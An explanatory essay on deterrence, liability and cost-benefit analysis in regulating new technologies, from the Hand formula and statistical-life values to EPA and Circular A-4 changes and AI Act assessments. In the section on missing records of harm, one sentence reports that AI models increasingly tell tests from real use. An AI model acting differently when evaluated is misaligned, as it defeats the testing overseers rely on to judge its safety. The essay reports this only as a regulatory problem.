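# Deterrence, liability and cost-benefit analysis in the regulation of new technologies

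## The three tools and what makes new technologies hard for them

Law and economics is the study of how legal rules change people's behavior and what those changes cost. Its scholars have studied three main tools for controlling the dangers of technologies such as nuclear reactors, new vaccines and advanced AI systems. In cost-benefit analysis, a regulator works out whether a safety rule would prevent more harm than it costs. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and victims usually enforce it by suing. A fine is a payment to the state for doing harm or breaking a rule. Liability and fines both work through deterrence, which means changing how a firm or person behaves by making them expect to pay.

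### Externalities

The underlying problem is externalities, which are costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who choose it and profit from it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes the risks of advanced AI as externalities. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, create risks that they do not bear, such as the risk that a system helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The textbook response is to make whoever creates such a cost pay for it.

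A firm that considers only its own finances can take too much risk, even without bad motives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company flies delivery drones over a town. A serious crash would do $10 million of damage to people on the ground, and the chance of a crash in any year depends on how much the company spends on safety. The expected harm per year is that chance multiplied by $10 million.

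| What the company does | Yearly spending on care | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flight tests | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Flight tests and a back-up motor | $400,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $700,000 |

If the company pays nothing for crashes, it takes no precautions, because that is cheapest for the company. Counting everyone, flight tests are better by $400,000 a year. (A real company would lose a drone and perhaps some customers in a crash, so part of the harm would reach its books anyway. The externality is the rest.)

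The back-up motor would make the town even safer, but it isn't worth buying because it costs another $200,000 and prevents only $100,000 of expected harm. "Too much risk" therefore means more risk than remains when the total cost of precautions and accidents is as low as possible, and some risk usually remains at that point. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) expresses the same aim in symbols. If x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does, the best x for society is the one that minimizes x + p(x)h. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, so beyond some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

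### One comparison, made by different people

Each tool is a way of getting the company to run the flight tests, and each uses the calculation in the table. The tools differ in who does the calculation and when.

A regulator who uses cost-benefit analysis estimates the costs and the chances of a crash in advance, finds that flight tests have the lowest total cost, and requires every drone company to run them before launch. The company then only has to think about compliance, not about crashes. But the regulator has to get the estimates right using only what is known at that stage.

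Liability leaves the cost-benefit calculation to the company. If it must pay $10 million whenever one of its drones crashes, the last column of the table shows the company's own costs, and it chooses flight tests without being ordered to. This holds only if the company can pay the damages, which a judgment-proof firm cannot. A fine of $10 million per crash would have the same effect on the company, but the money would go to the state instead of the victims. The state can also fine the company for skipping the tests, whether or not a drone crashes, but someone must first decide that the tests are worth requiring. If an inspector is certain to notice, any fine above $200,000 makes testing cheaper than skipping the tests. If offenders often escape, the fine has to be larger, by a formula given later in the discussion of the size of penalties.

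A court does the sum afterwards, or part of it. How much depends on the legal rule, and here a few terms need fixing:

- Negligence is liability only if the firm took less than reasonable care.
- Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the firm was.
- Compensatory damages are money that makes good the victim's loss.
- Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of the victim's loss, to punish or deter.

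Shavell points out that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence it must also determine the best level of care and how much care the firm actually took. US courts use negligence for most accidents and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In the simplest case, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care. Under strict liability, the drone company that tests expects to pay $600,000 a year, made up of $200,000 for the tests and $400,000 for the crashes that still happen. Under negligence, with flight tests as the standard of reasonable care, it pays only the $200,000, and the victims bear the $400,000 in crash losses. If it skips the tests, it expects to pay $1 million under either rule, so it tests under both. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with the general proof, from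 1973. The proof depends on the assumptions that courts set the standard correctly and that damages equal the harm.

All of these people need an estimate of the risk. Weil makes this point in response to the worry that juries could never judge how dangerous an AI system was. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to answer the same question, and has to answer it earlier. By the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and how it failed is evidence of how risky it was to deploy. Weil is arguing for liability, but the point about timing holds whichever tool one prefers. This better evidence becomes available only after someone has been harmed.

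### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of the comparison comes from Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Hand had to divide the loss of the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor on 4 January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had badly adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a pier. The row drifted off, and the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. The tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody told them it was leaking. The man employed to mind the barge had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later.

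The tug's side was plainly at fault for the drifting. It was harder to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners company, had also been careless in leaving the barge unattended. Hand reviewed decisions about absent bargees going back to 1843 and found no general rule. He reasoned that there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that change with place and time: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P times L.

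Hand put no numbers into the formula, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a bargee's working day costs the owner $5, and an unattended barge that breaks loose does $25,000 of damage that a bargee would have prevented. In a crowded wartime harbour, the chance of this on a given day might be 1 in 1,000. P times L is then $25, more than the bargee costs, so the owner should have a man aboard. In a quiet basin where the chance is 1 in 10,000, P times L is only $2.50, and the owner may leave the barge empty.

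The court ruled narrowly that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away, and left open whether he had to be there at night. Even a bargee who lived on the barge, Hand wrote, "must go ashore at times". Conners recovered in full for the collision damage, which a bargee could not have prevented, but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The court was therefore using what became the most famous test of an injurer's negligence to judge how well a victim had looked after its own property.

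Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P in the formula should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. In the back-up motor example, the drones have a 4% chance of a crash after flight tests, and the motor lowers it to 3%. With a loss of $10 million, the motor prevents $100,000 of expected harm. This is less than its $200,000 price, so the company is not negligent for leaving it out. Using the full 4% as P would give $400,000 and wrongly make the company negligent.

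### Where the ideas came from

Eighteenth-century writers such as Beccaria and Bentham treated punishment as a price that deters, but economists took little interest in the idea until the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, analysed crimes as one kind of externality. He argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, and that the state should choose the policing and penalties that minimise society's total loss. Guido Calabresi applied similar reasoning to accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which took it as an axiom that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that before Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase, people thought the only economic question about accidents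 was how best to compensate the victims. Steven Shavell then turned the informal arguments into models. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules encourage people to reduce accident losses, and Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation as ways to control the same risks. Cost-benefit analysis took hold in US government separately. In 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and told them to choose the option with the largest net benefit (Federal Register, 1981).

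President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs. It is still in force but has less practical effect than it once did. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes a January 2025 order by President Trump that requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and offset the new rule's costs with the savings. That test compares only costs and leaves out the benefits of rules. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) criticises a later memo that lists benefits of deregulation which agencies need not quantify, such as greater private freedom. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi concede that earlier administrations also issued favoured rules without adequate analysis, but they think the recent changes go further because they weaken the review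 itself.

### Three difficulties

Cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be in money. Making a firm pay for harm also requires a link between the firm and the people it hurt. Any of these may be missing for a new technology.

**No record of past harm.** Hand had a century of decisions about drifting barges, and anyone could have estimated P by counting accidents in the harbour. Advanced AI has no such record for the outcomes that worry people most. It has a short record of smaller harms. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that US courts have started on the first major batch of injury suits over the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, and the alleged harms include suicides. But a handful of such cases is almost no guide to how often a model might help someone build a bioweapon. Bengio,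 Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call the result an "evidence dilemma". The systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. Testing before release would be the natural substitute for a record, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good result less reassuring. When nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the calculation above cannot be done in its usual form.

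**Harm may be spread over many people or have many causes.** Coal-fired power is the standard example. Weil calls the global harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide relatively transparent, and economists publish estimates of it, but nobody can readily trace a particular flood or failed harvest to a particular power plant. A regulator can therefore do a cost-benefit analysis of coal, while a court has great trouble finding the right defendant. Harm spread over many people can also go uncompensated when the injurer is known. A plant that costs ten million people $3 each does $30 million of harm, but none of them will hire a lawyer to recover $3. Shavell lists both problems, injurers who are hard to identify and victims who are deterred by the cost of litigation, as reasons why firms escape paying for harm they have done.

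Cost-benefit analysis is harder when a harm has no market price. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage health, but no market sets a price for avoiding illness or early death. Regulators have to construct one, usually from the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small risk reductions expected to save one life among them. The US Environmental Protection Agency had put money values on health benefits for some thirty years. In January 2026 it issued a rule limiting nitrogen oxides from gas turbines without doing so, saying that the estimates were too uncertain, from the air-quality modelling to the valuation of early deaths. It described the possible health effects in words and the costs to business in dollars. Fraas and colleagues object that health will now carry less weight in any judgement of the rule. They are very likely right, because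 a benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to the total that is compared with the costs.

Courts do something similar when they exclude a loss from damages because they consider it too speculative, such as the profits a shop will lose after a fire. Shavell suggests that a rough, inexpensive estimate may be better than leaving such a loss out. The problem also arises outside new technology. The official figures Becker used for the cost of crime in 1965 counted a murder victim's lost earnings but not the value of the life itself, and Becker warned that the total of about $15 billion might be a significant understatement.

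## Estimating the costs and benefits of a rule

A regulator judges a safety rule by comparing what would happen with the rule to what would happen without it. US agencies do this under Circular A-4, a guidance document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

Suppose that each year developers release 20 new AI products that recommend drug doses to hospital staff, and that bad recommendations sometimes kill patients. A health regulator proposes requiring every product to pass an independent test before any hospital uses it.

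### The baseline and the alternatives

The baseline is the future without the rule, which may differ from the present. Suppose eight of the 20 developers would pay for an independent test anyway because their customers insist on one. The rule changes nothing for those eight, so the analyst leaves out both the cost of their tests and the deaths those tests prevent. Without the rule, the other 12 products would go untested and kill 20 patients a year. An analyst who counted all 20 tests as costs of the rule would overstate its testing costs by two-thirds.

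In practice, setting a baseline involves some guesswork. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's January 2026 gas turbine rule relaxes the limit on nitrogen oxides for one class of large, efficient turbines, so the agency's analysts had to guess what power companies would have built otherwise (EPA 2026). The old standard allowed 15 parts per million, but EPA assumed companies would have built turbines that emit only 9, because its market research showed that turbines had become cleaner since it wrote the standard. If EPA had used the legal limit as the baseline, its estimate of the added pollution would have been lower.

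The regulator also has to consider alternative rules. In the dosing example, it might test only the four products that handle the most dangerous drugs, if those four cause 16 of the 20 deaths. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, distinguishes two ways of comparing such options. In cost-effectiveness analysis, the regulator takes a target as given, such as a certain cut in deaths, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. In cost-benefit analysis, it also considers whether the target is worth reaching.

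Cost-benefit analysis rarely covers rules that no agency has proposed. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks agencies' analyses, mostly reacts to what agencies send it. Agencies choose what to work on under pressure from courts, Congress, interest groups and the news, and nobody requires them to pick the problem where a rule would do the most good. Livermore thinks this matters most for catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, because government is more likely to worsen them by doing nothing than by acting rashly. Under George W. Bush, OIRA set a partial precedent for fixing this by sending agencies "prompt letters" about worthwhile actions they were neglecting.

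### Compliance costs and delay

If a test costs $5 million, testing all 12 products costs developers $60 million a year, and testing only the four riskiest costs $20 million.

The test also takes three months, during which hospitals go without products that mostly help. If each month of delay costs patients and hospitals $1 million per product, the total is $36 million a year for a rule covering all 12 products and $12 million for one covering four. Analysts can easily miss this cost, because no firm is billed for it and the family of a patient whom the product would have saved never finds out. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it was very large for medicines. After Congress required drug makers in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding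 useless ones. Critics replied that the fall had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries, so it is unclear how much of it the law caused.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose testing would prevent half of the deaths. The full rule then saves 10 lives a year and the narrow one saves eight. To compare these benefits with the costs, the analyst needs the value of a statistical life.

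Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. If two warehouse jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more, ten thousand workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $14.2 million a year, and the extra risk kills one of them a year on average. The value of a statistical life in this example is therefore $14.2 million. This is the total that many workers accept for a small risk each, not the amount one worker would accept for certain death. Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists compare thousands of workers, control statistically for factors such as education, age and industry, and divide the remaining difference in pay by the difference in risk.

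Using the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate the value of safety assumes that workers know the risks and could have taken another job. If they underestimate the danger or have no choice, the pay gap will be too small. It can also be too large, since dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting as well, and part of the extra pay is for that.

Economists also use surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something like a car with a lower chance of a fatal crash. Surveys can cover retired people and risks unlike workplace accidents, such as cancer. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and their answers can be odd. People often offer about the same amount for a risk reduction of 2 in 10,000 as for 1 in 10,000, which makes the value per life calculated from the larger reduction about half as big.

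US agencies use similar but not identical figures:

- The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The method dates from the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which averaged nine wage studies to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department has raised the figure since then in line with prices and real incomes.
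- EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million after inflation. It comes from 26 older studies, 21 of wages and five of surveys.
- The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it dropped the doubling in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages.

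Agencies value an injury as a fraction of a death. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values a "serious" injury at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.5 million at today's value of a life.

With the Transportation figure, the full testing rule saves lives worth $142 million a year and costs $96 million, for a net benefit of $46 million. The narrow rule saves lives worth $113.6 million and costs $32 million, for a net benefit of $81.6 million. Extending the rule from four products to 12 costs an extra $64 million and saves two more lives, worth $28.4 million. The full rule passes a cost-benefit test if it is the only option, but the regulator should choose the narrow one.

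### Discounting

Costs often come years before benefits, and analysts give less weight to money that comes later. They do this partly because money can earn a return in the meantime and partly because people generally prefer to have things sooner. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over long periods. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. In EPA's turbine analysis, efficient turbines cost more to build but save fuel for 30 years. EPA estimates a net saving of $53 million to $106 million at 3%, but $21.5 million to $43 million at 7%. Harm to people not yet born raises further problems, which are better discussed with the valuation of catastrophes.

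### When the answer flips

Every number in the testing example is an estimate. The table shows the yearly net benefit, in millions of dollars, when one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Test all 12 products | Test the riskiest four |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +46.0 | +81.6 |
| Baseline: hospital pharmacists already catch half of the fatal errors | −25.0 | +24.8 |
| Effectiveness: tests prevent 30% of deaths, not 50% | −10.8 | +36.2 |
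| Delay: tests take nine months, not three | −26.0 | +57.6 |
| Timing: deaths come ten years later, at a 3% discount rate | +9.7 | +52.5 |
| Timing: deaths come ten years later, at a 7% discount rate | −23.8 | +25.7 |

The full rule fails the cost-benefit test if the baseline has fewer than about 14 deaths a year, if tests prevent less than 34% of them, or if testing takes more than about seven months. A regulator is unlikely to know any of these numbers that precisely for a new kind of product. The timing rows would apply to a product such as software that sets radiation doses for scans and causes cancers a decade later. In that case, the sign of the net benefit depends only on the discount rate, and it changes at about 4%.

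The narrow rule has the higher net benefit in every row. That is a better reason to choose it than the result in the first row alone, which depends on all the guesses being right.

Some changes to the baseline do not affect whether the rule is worth having. If half of the 12 developers decided to test voluntarily, and their products were as dangerous as the rest, the rule's costs and benefits would both halve, so its benefits would still exceed its costs. Its costs would exceed its benefits only if the remaining products each did less harm.

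### Who gains, who loses and what has no price

The net figure doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, developers pay for the tests and probably pass some of the cost on to hospitals. Patients who would have received a wrong dose gain, and patients who needed the product during the three-month wait lose. A $5 million test may be a minor expense for a large company but put a small one out of business. The usual economic standard requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, not that they actually do so.

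Some effects cannot be priced. Testing dosing software, for example, would teach regulators how it fails and help them with later products, but nobody can say what that knowledge is worth. The analyst describes such effects in words, and the decision-maker has to weigh them. A break-even analysis can help by calculating how large the unpriced benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost.

### Circular A-4 from 2003 to today

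OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a draft of its replacement for OMB, calls the 2003 Circular a durable framework but thinks economists had learned enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update. The Biden administration published one in November 2023. The most important change was to discounting. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies are supposed to show results at both 3% and 7%, roughly the returns on government bonds and on private investment. The new version dropped the 7% rate and used 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects more than 140 years away, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. It also included much more guidance on assessing who gains and who loses.

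According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new Circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered the rescission in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. OMB reinstated the 2003 text, so agencies again use discount rates of 3% and 7%. In the scan example, an analysis under the current Circular would report that the full testing rule passes at one rate and fails at the other.

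OMB had sought peer review and public comment for the 2023 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* notes that the reversal had received neither nearly ten months after Trump's order. EPA's software for estimating the health effects of air pollution still used a rate of 2% by default, and the agency told staff to enter the older rates by hand.

### EPA stops pricing health benefits

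EPA's decision to stop putting money values on the health effects of fine particles and ozone is a larger change than the return to old discount rates, because the health benefits of reducing these pollutants have made up most of the total estimated benefits of federal rules in recent decades. In 2024, for example, EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion.

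EPA (2026) gives several reasons for no longer putting a dollar value on the health effects of pollution. It says its earlier single-figure estimates gave a "false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton does far more damage upwind of a city than in a desert. Health effects are also less certain where the air already meets the national standard. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), an EPA spokesperson says that leaving out a dollar value is not the same as ignoring health. The agency says it will resume assigning dollar values once its models are good enough.

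Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer these points. EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. Outside scientific panels repeatedly approved its methods, and they also found that the evidence supports counting harm below the national standard. EPA also still puts a dollar figure on costs, even though they are uncertain too. Hubbell led the EPA team that built its benefits software, so he is defending his own work, but the point about costs is hard to answer. In the turbine analysis, EPA gives compliance costs to three significant figures while conceding that they are probably too high, because it lacked data on the cheaper controls that smaller turbines would use and substituted the cost of more expensive ones.

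The criticism of the per-ton average is fair, but it is a reason to report a wider range or run a better model, rather than to give no dollar estimate. EPA estimates that the rule will save industry $34 million to $87 million by 2032 at a 3% discount rate. Over the same years, its yearly figures add up to anything from a 765-ton fall in nitrogen oxides to a 220-ton rise, depending on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. Without a dollar estimate of the health effects, a reader can't tell whether they are a small added benefit or a cost that offsets part of the savings. EPA's 2024 analysis had valued the benefits of a stricter draft of the rule at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

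Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that the repeal of standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of damage through air pollution, in addition to climate damage. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (October 2026), which covers a proposal to loosen rules on oil and gas wells, summarises the economic gains in millions of dollars and lists the added emissions separately.

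### Official analyses of AI rules

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding requirements for high-risk AI only, the same requirements plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, and binding requirements for all AI. It chose binding requirements for high-risk AI plus voluntary codes for other AI.

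In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission took as its typical case a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million across the EU by 2025. It described benefits, such as fewer violations of fundamental rights, but did not quantify them. The estimated costs were therefore low, but the assessment does not show that the benefits would exceed them. Its figures also exclude the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU added later and which matter most to frontier developers.

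Even the costs of the EU's AI Act were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, estimated them at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this ignored how few AI systems the Act would cover and how much of the required work careful firms already did. This disagreement about the baseline changes the estimate by tens of billions of euros.

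California's privacy regulator did estimate some benefits in dollars. Its 2024 assessment of a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits put the direct cost to business at about $3.5 billion in the first year, and projected that benefits would rise from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. But those benefits came from an expected fall in cybercrime, which has little to do with whether software rejects job applicants unfairly. A package can easily pass a cost-benefit test because one part of it is very good, just as the full testing rule passes because of the four dangerous products. The regulator later narrowed the automated-decision rules, among other changes, and cut its estimate of the first-year cost to about $1.2 billion.

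### How accurate the estimates have been

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted costs of 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, with the actual costs found in later studies. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. People often cite this result as proof that rules cost less than expected.

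Estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one factory or removing one ton of pollution, were often about right, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were overestimated largely because the rules did less than planned. Regulators had misjudged the baseline, or some firms hadn't complied. A rule that reaches half as many factories as expected costs half as much, but it also prevents less harm, so the benefits were probably overestimated too. But for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, unit costs were consistently lower than predicted, partly because firms found unforeseen, cheaper methods.

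In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) took three decisions that almost everyone now considers right and asked what a cost-benefit analysis would have recommended with the information available then. The decisions were to take lead out of petrol, to keep hydroelectric dams out of the Grand Canyon, and to cut the limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1. They concluded that cost-benefit analysis would have rejected all three.

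Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite the regulation of lead in petrol as a success. An EPA analysis in 1985 found that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead far exceeded the costs. But the analysis relied on evidence that blood lead levels had fallen as lead in petrol fell, and this evidence existed only because the government had started to restrict lead in the 1970s. For vinyl chloride, an analyst in 1974 would have weighed a small number of known deaths against industry forecasts of ruinous costs, which turned out to be far too high.

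Three cases picked by critics of cost-benefit analysis can't show how often the method goes wrong, and the article doesn't count the bad rules it has stopped. But the article identifies a problem that is likely to recur with new technologies. The first rule on a new hazard has to pass a cost-benefit test when the data are worst, even though the rule itself may produce the data that would have justified it.

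### Objections to pricing lives and health

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that lives are not commodities and that treating them as if they had a price degrades them. Defenders of the practice reply that the price is for small risks, which people routinely trade off against money, and that a regulator who refuses to name a figure still uses one implicitly. For example, a regulator who chooses the narrow testing rule declines to spend $64 million to save two more lives, and so values a life at less than $32 million.

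That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't deal with consent.

The worker in the riskier warehouse gets $1,420 for accepting the extra danger, while a patient who receives a dose from an untested product gets nothing and may not know about the risk. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that most people gain more than they lose over hundreds of rules. This is plausible when different people bear the risk each time, but much less plausible when the same people do, such as those who live next to a power plant.

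A related objection is that cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to the poor. Richer people will pay more for safety, which is why the Department of Transportation raises its figure for the value of a life as Americans get richer. The same reasoning, applied between groups, gives poorer people's lives a lower value. In 1995 a chapter of a UN climate report valued a death in a rich country at about 15 times a death in the poorest ones, and several governments protested. US agencies avoid the problem for deaths by using one figure for everybody, but it remains for other losses. A flood that destroys a cheap house counts for less than one that destroys an expensive house, even if the owner of the cheap house loses everything.

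One remedy is to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could do this. The 2023 Circular allowed it and suggested a formula under which a dollar to a household on half the median income counted as about $2.64, but OMB ended that option when it withdrew the Circular. Many economists prefer to choose the rules with the largest unweighted net benefit and help the poor through taxes and transfers instead. This works only if those transfers are actually made. It also makes little sense for rules whose purpose is to transfer money. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis gives no useful guidance on such rules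 because it leaves out the transfers they are meant to make.

Critics also say that analysts neglect effects they can't count. This is the complaint about EPA's turbine analysis, and it applies equally to the AI Act assessment. Defenders point out that Circular A-4 tells agencies to discuss effects they can't price, and Phillips-Robins proposes going further for extreme risks by requiring a full written justification alongside the numbers. Written reasons help only if officials are willing to let them change the decision. In the dosing example, if pharmacists already catch half of the fatal errors, the benefits of testing all 12 products fall $25 million a year short of the costs. A regulator who still wants the full rule should be prepared to explain why learning how these products fail is worth at least that much.

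## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

In the drug-dosing example, the regulator could at least guess how many patients the untested products would kill. For some dangers of a new technology, nobody has a sound basis even for a guess. What an analyst can do then depends on how much is missing. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes four situations:

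- Risk: the analyst knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. A large trial might show that a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000.
- Bounded uncertainty: the analyst knows the outcomes but can only give a range for the probability. Engineers might agree that a dam's chance of failing in any year is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, and be unable to say more.
- Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight: the analyst can describe the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. One of Sunstein's examples is the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years.
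- Ignorance: the analyst doesn't know what the outcomes are. When manufacturers began selling CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, nobody had thought of damage to the ozone layer as something that could happen.

These situations differ by degree. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is almost the same as a known risk, while a range of 1% to 99% gives almost no information. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that advanced AI involves ignorance as well as Knightian uncertainty. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and only needs to find out how often it happens, but nobody can list all the ways an AI system might cause a disaster.

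Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think an attack on it that day is very unlikely, even if they say the odds are unknowable. Phillips-Robins uses this argument to reject the idea of unknowable probabilities in policymaking, and describes a related argument that people who bet on inconsistent odds lose money. Suppose an official would sell a ticket that pays $100 if a disaster happens for $30, and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't for $60. Anyone who buys both pays $90 and collects $100 whether or not the disaster happens, so the official loses $10. Declining to bet would avoid the loss, but a regulator has to decide, since leaving a technology alone is also a decision.

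Experiments give some reason to doubt Friedman. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes one with two urns, the first holding half red balls and half blue, and the second holding both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whether they are betting on red or blue, and no single probability for the second urn can explain both choices. Sunstein accepts that choices often imply probabilities but doesn't think this settles much. One could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but the dogs may still face odds that nobody knows. A probability inferred from a choice is evidence about the chooser rather than the danger. But Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually name some range, so an analyst should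 look for one first.

### Break-even analysis

When a regulator knows the range of possible benefits but not their probabilities, break-even analysis may be enough to make a decision without them. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it because the benefits exceed the costs by at least $50 million. In another, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would lose at least $100 million in net benefits.

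Probabilities start to matter when the range of possible outcomes includes both net gains and net losses. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are either $50 million or $5 billion. The rule breaks even if the higher figure has about a 1% chance, because 99% of $50 million plus 1% of $5 billion is roughly $100 million. An analyst who can say only that the chance is well above 1% can still recommend the rule.

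The method fails without bounds. Sunstein imagines a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious possible harms, all of unknown probability. If the worst harm would cost $900 billion, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 0.1%. If the worst harm is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and it can keep falling if nobody can put a limit on the harm. The analyst can calculate a threshold for each guess about the damage but cannot tell whether the true probability is above it.

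### Treating every outcome as equally likely

When the probabilities are unknown, one option is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Philosophers call this the Principle of Insufficient Reason, and surveys suggest that people sometimes follow it. Sunstein considers it arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no more reason to think them equal than unequal.

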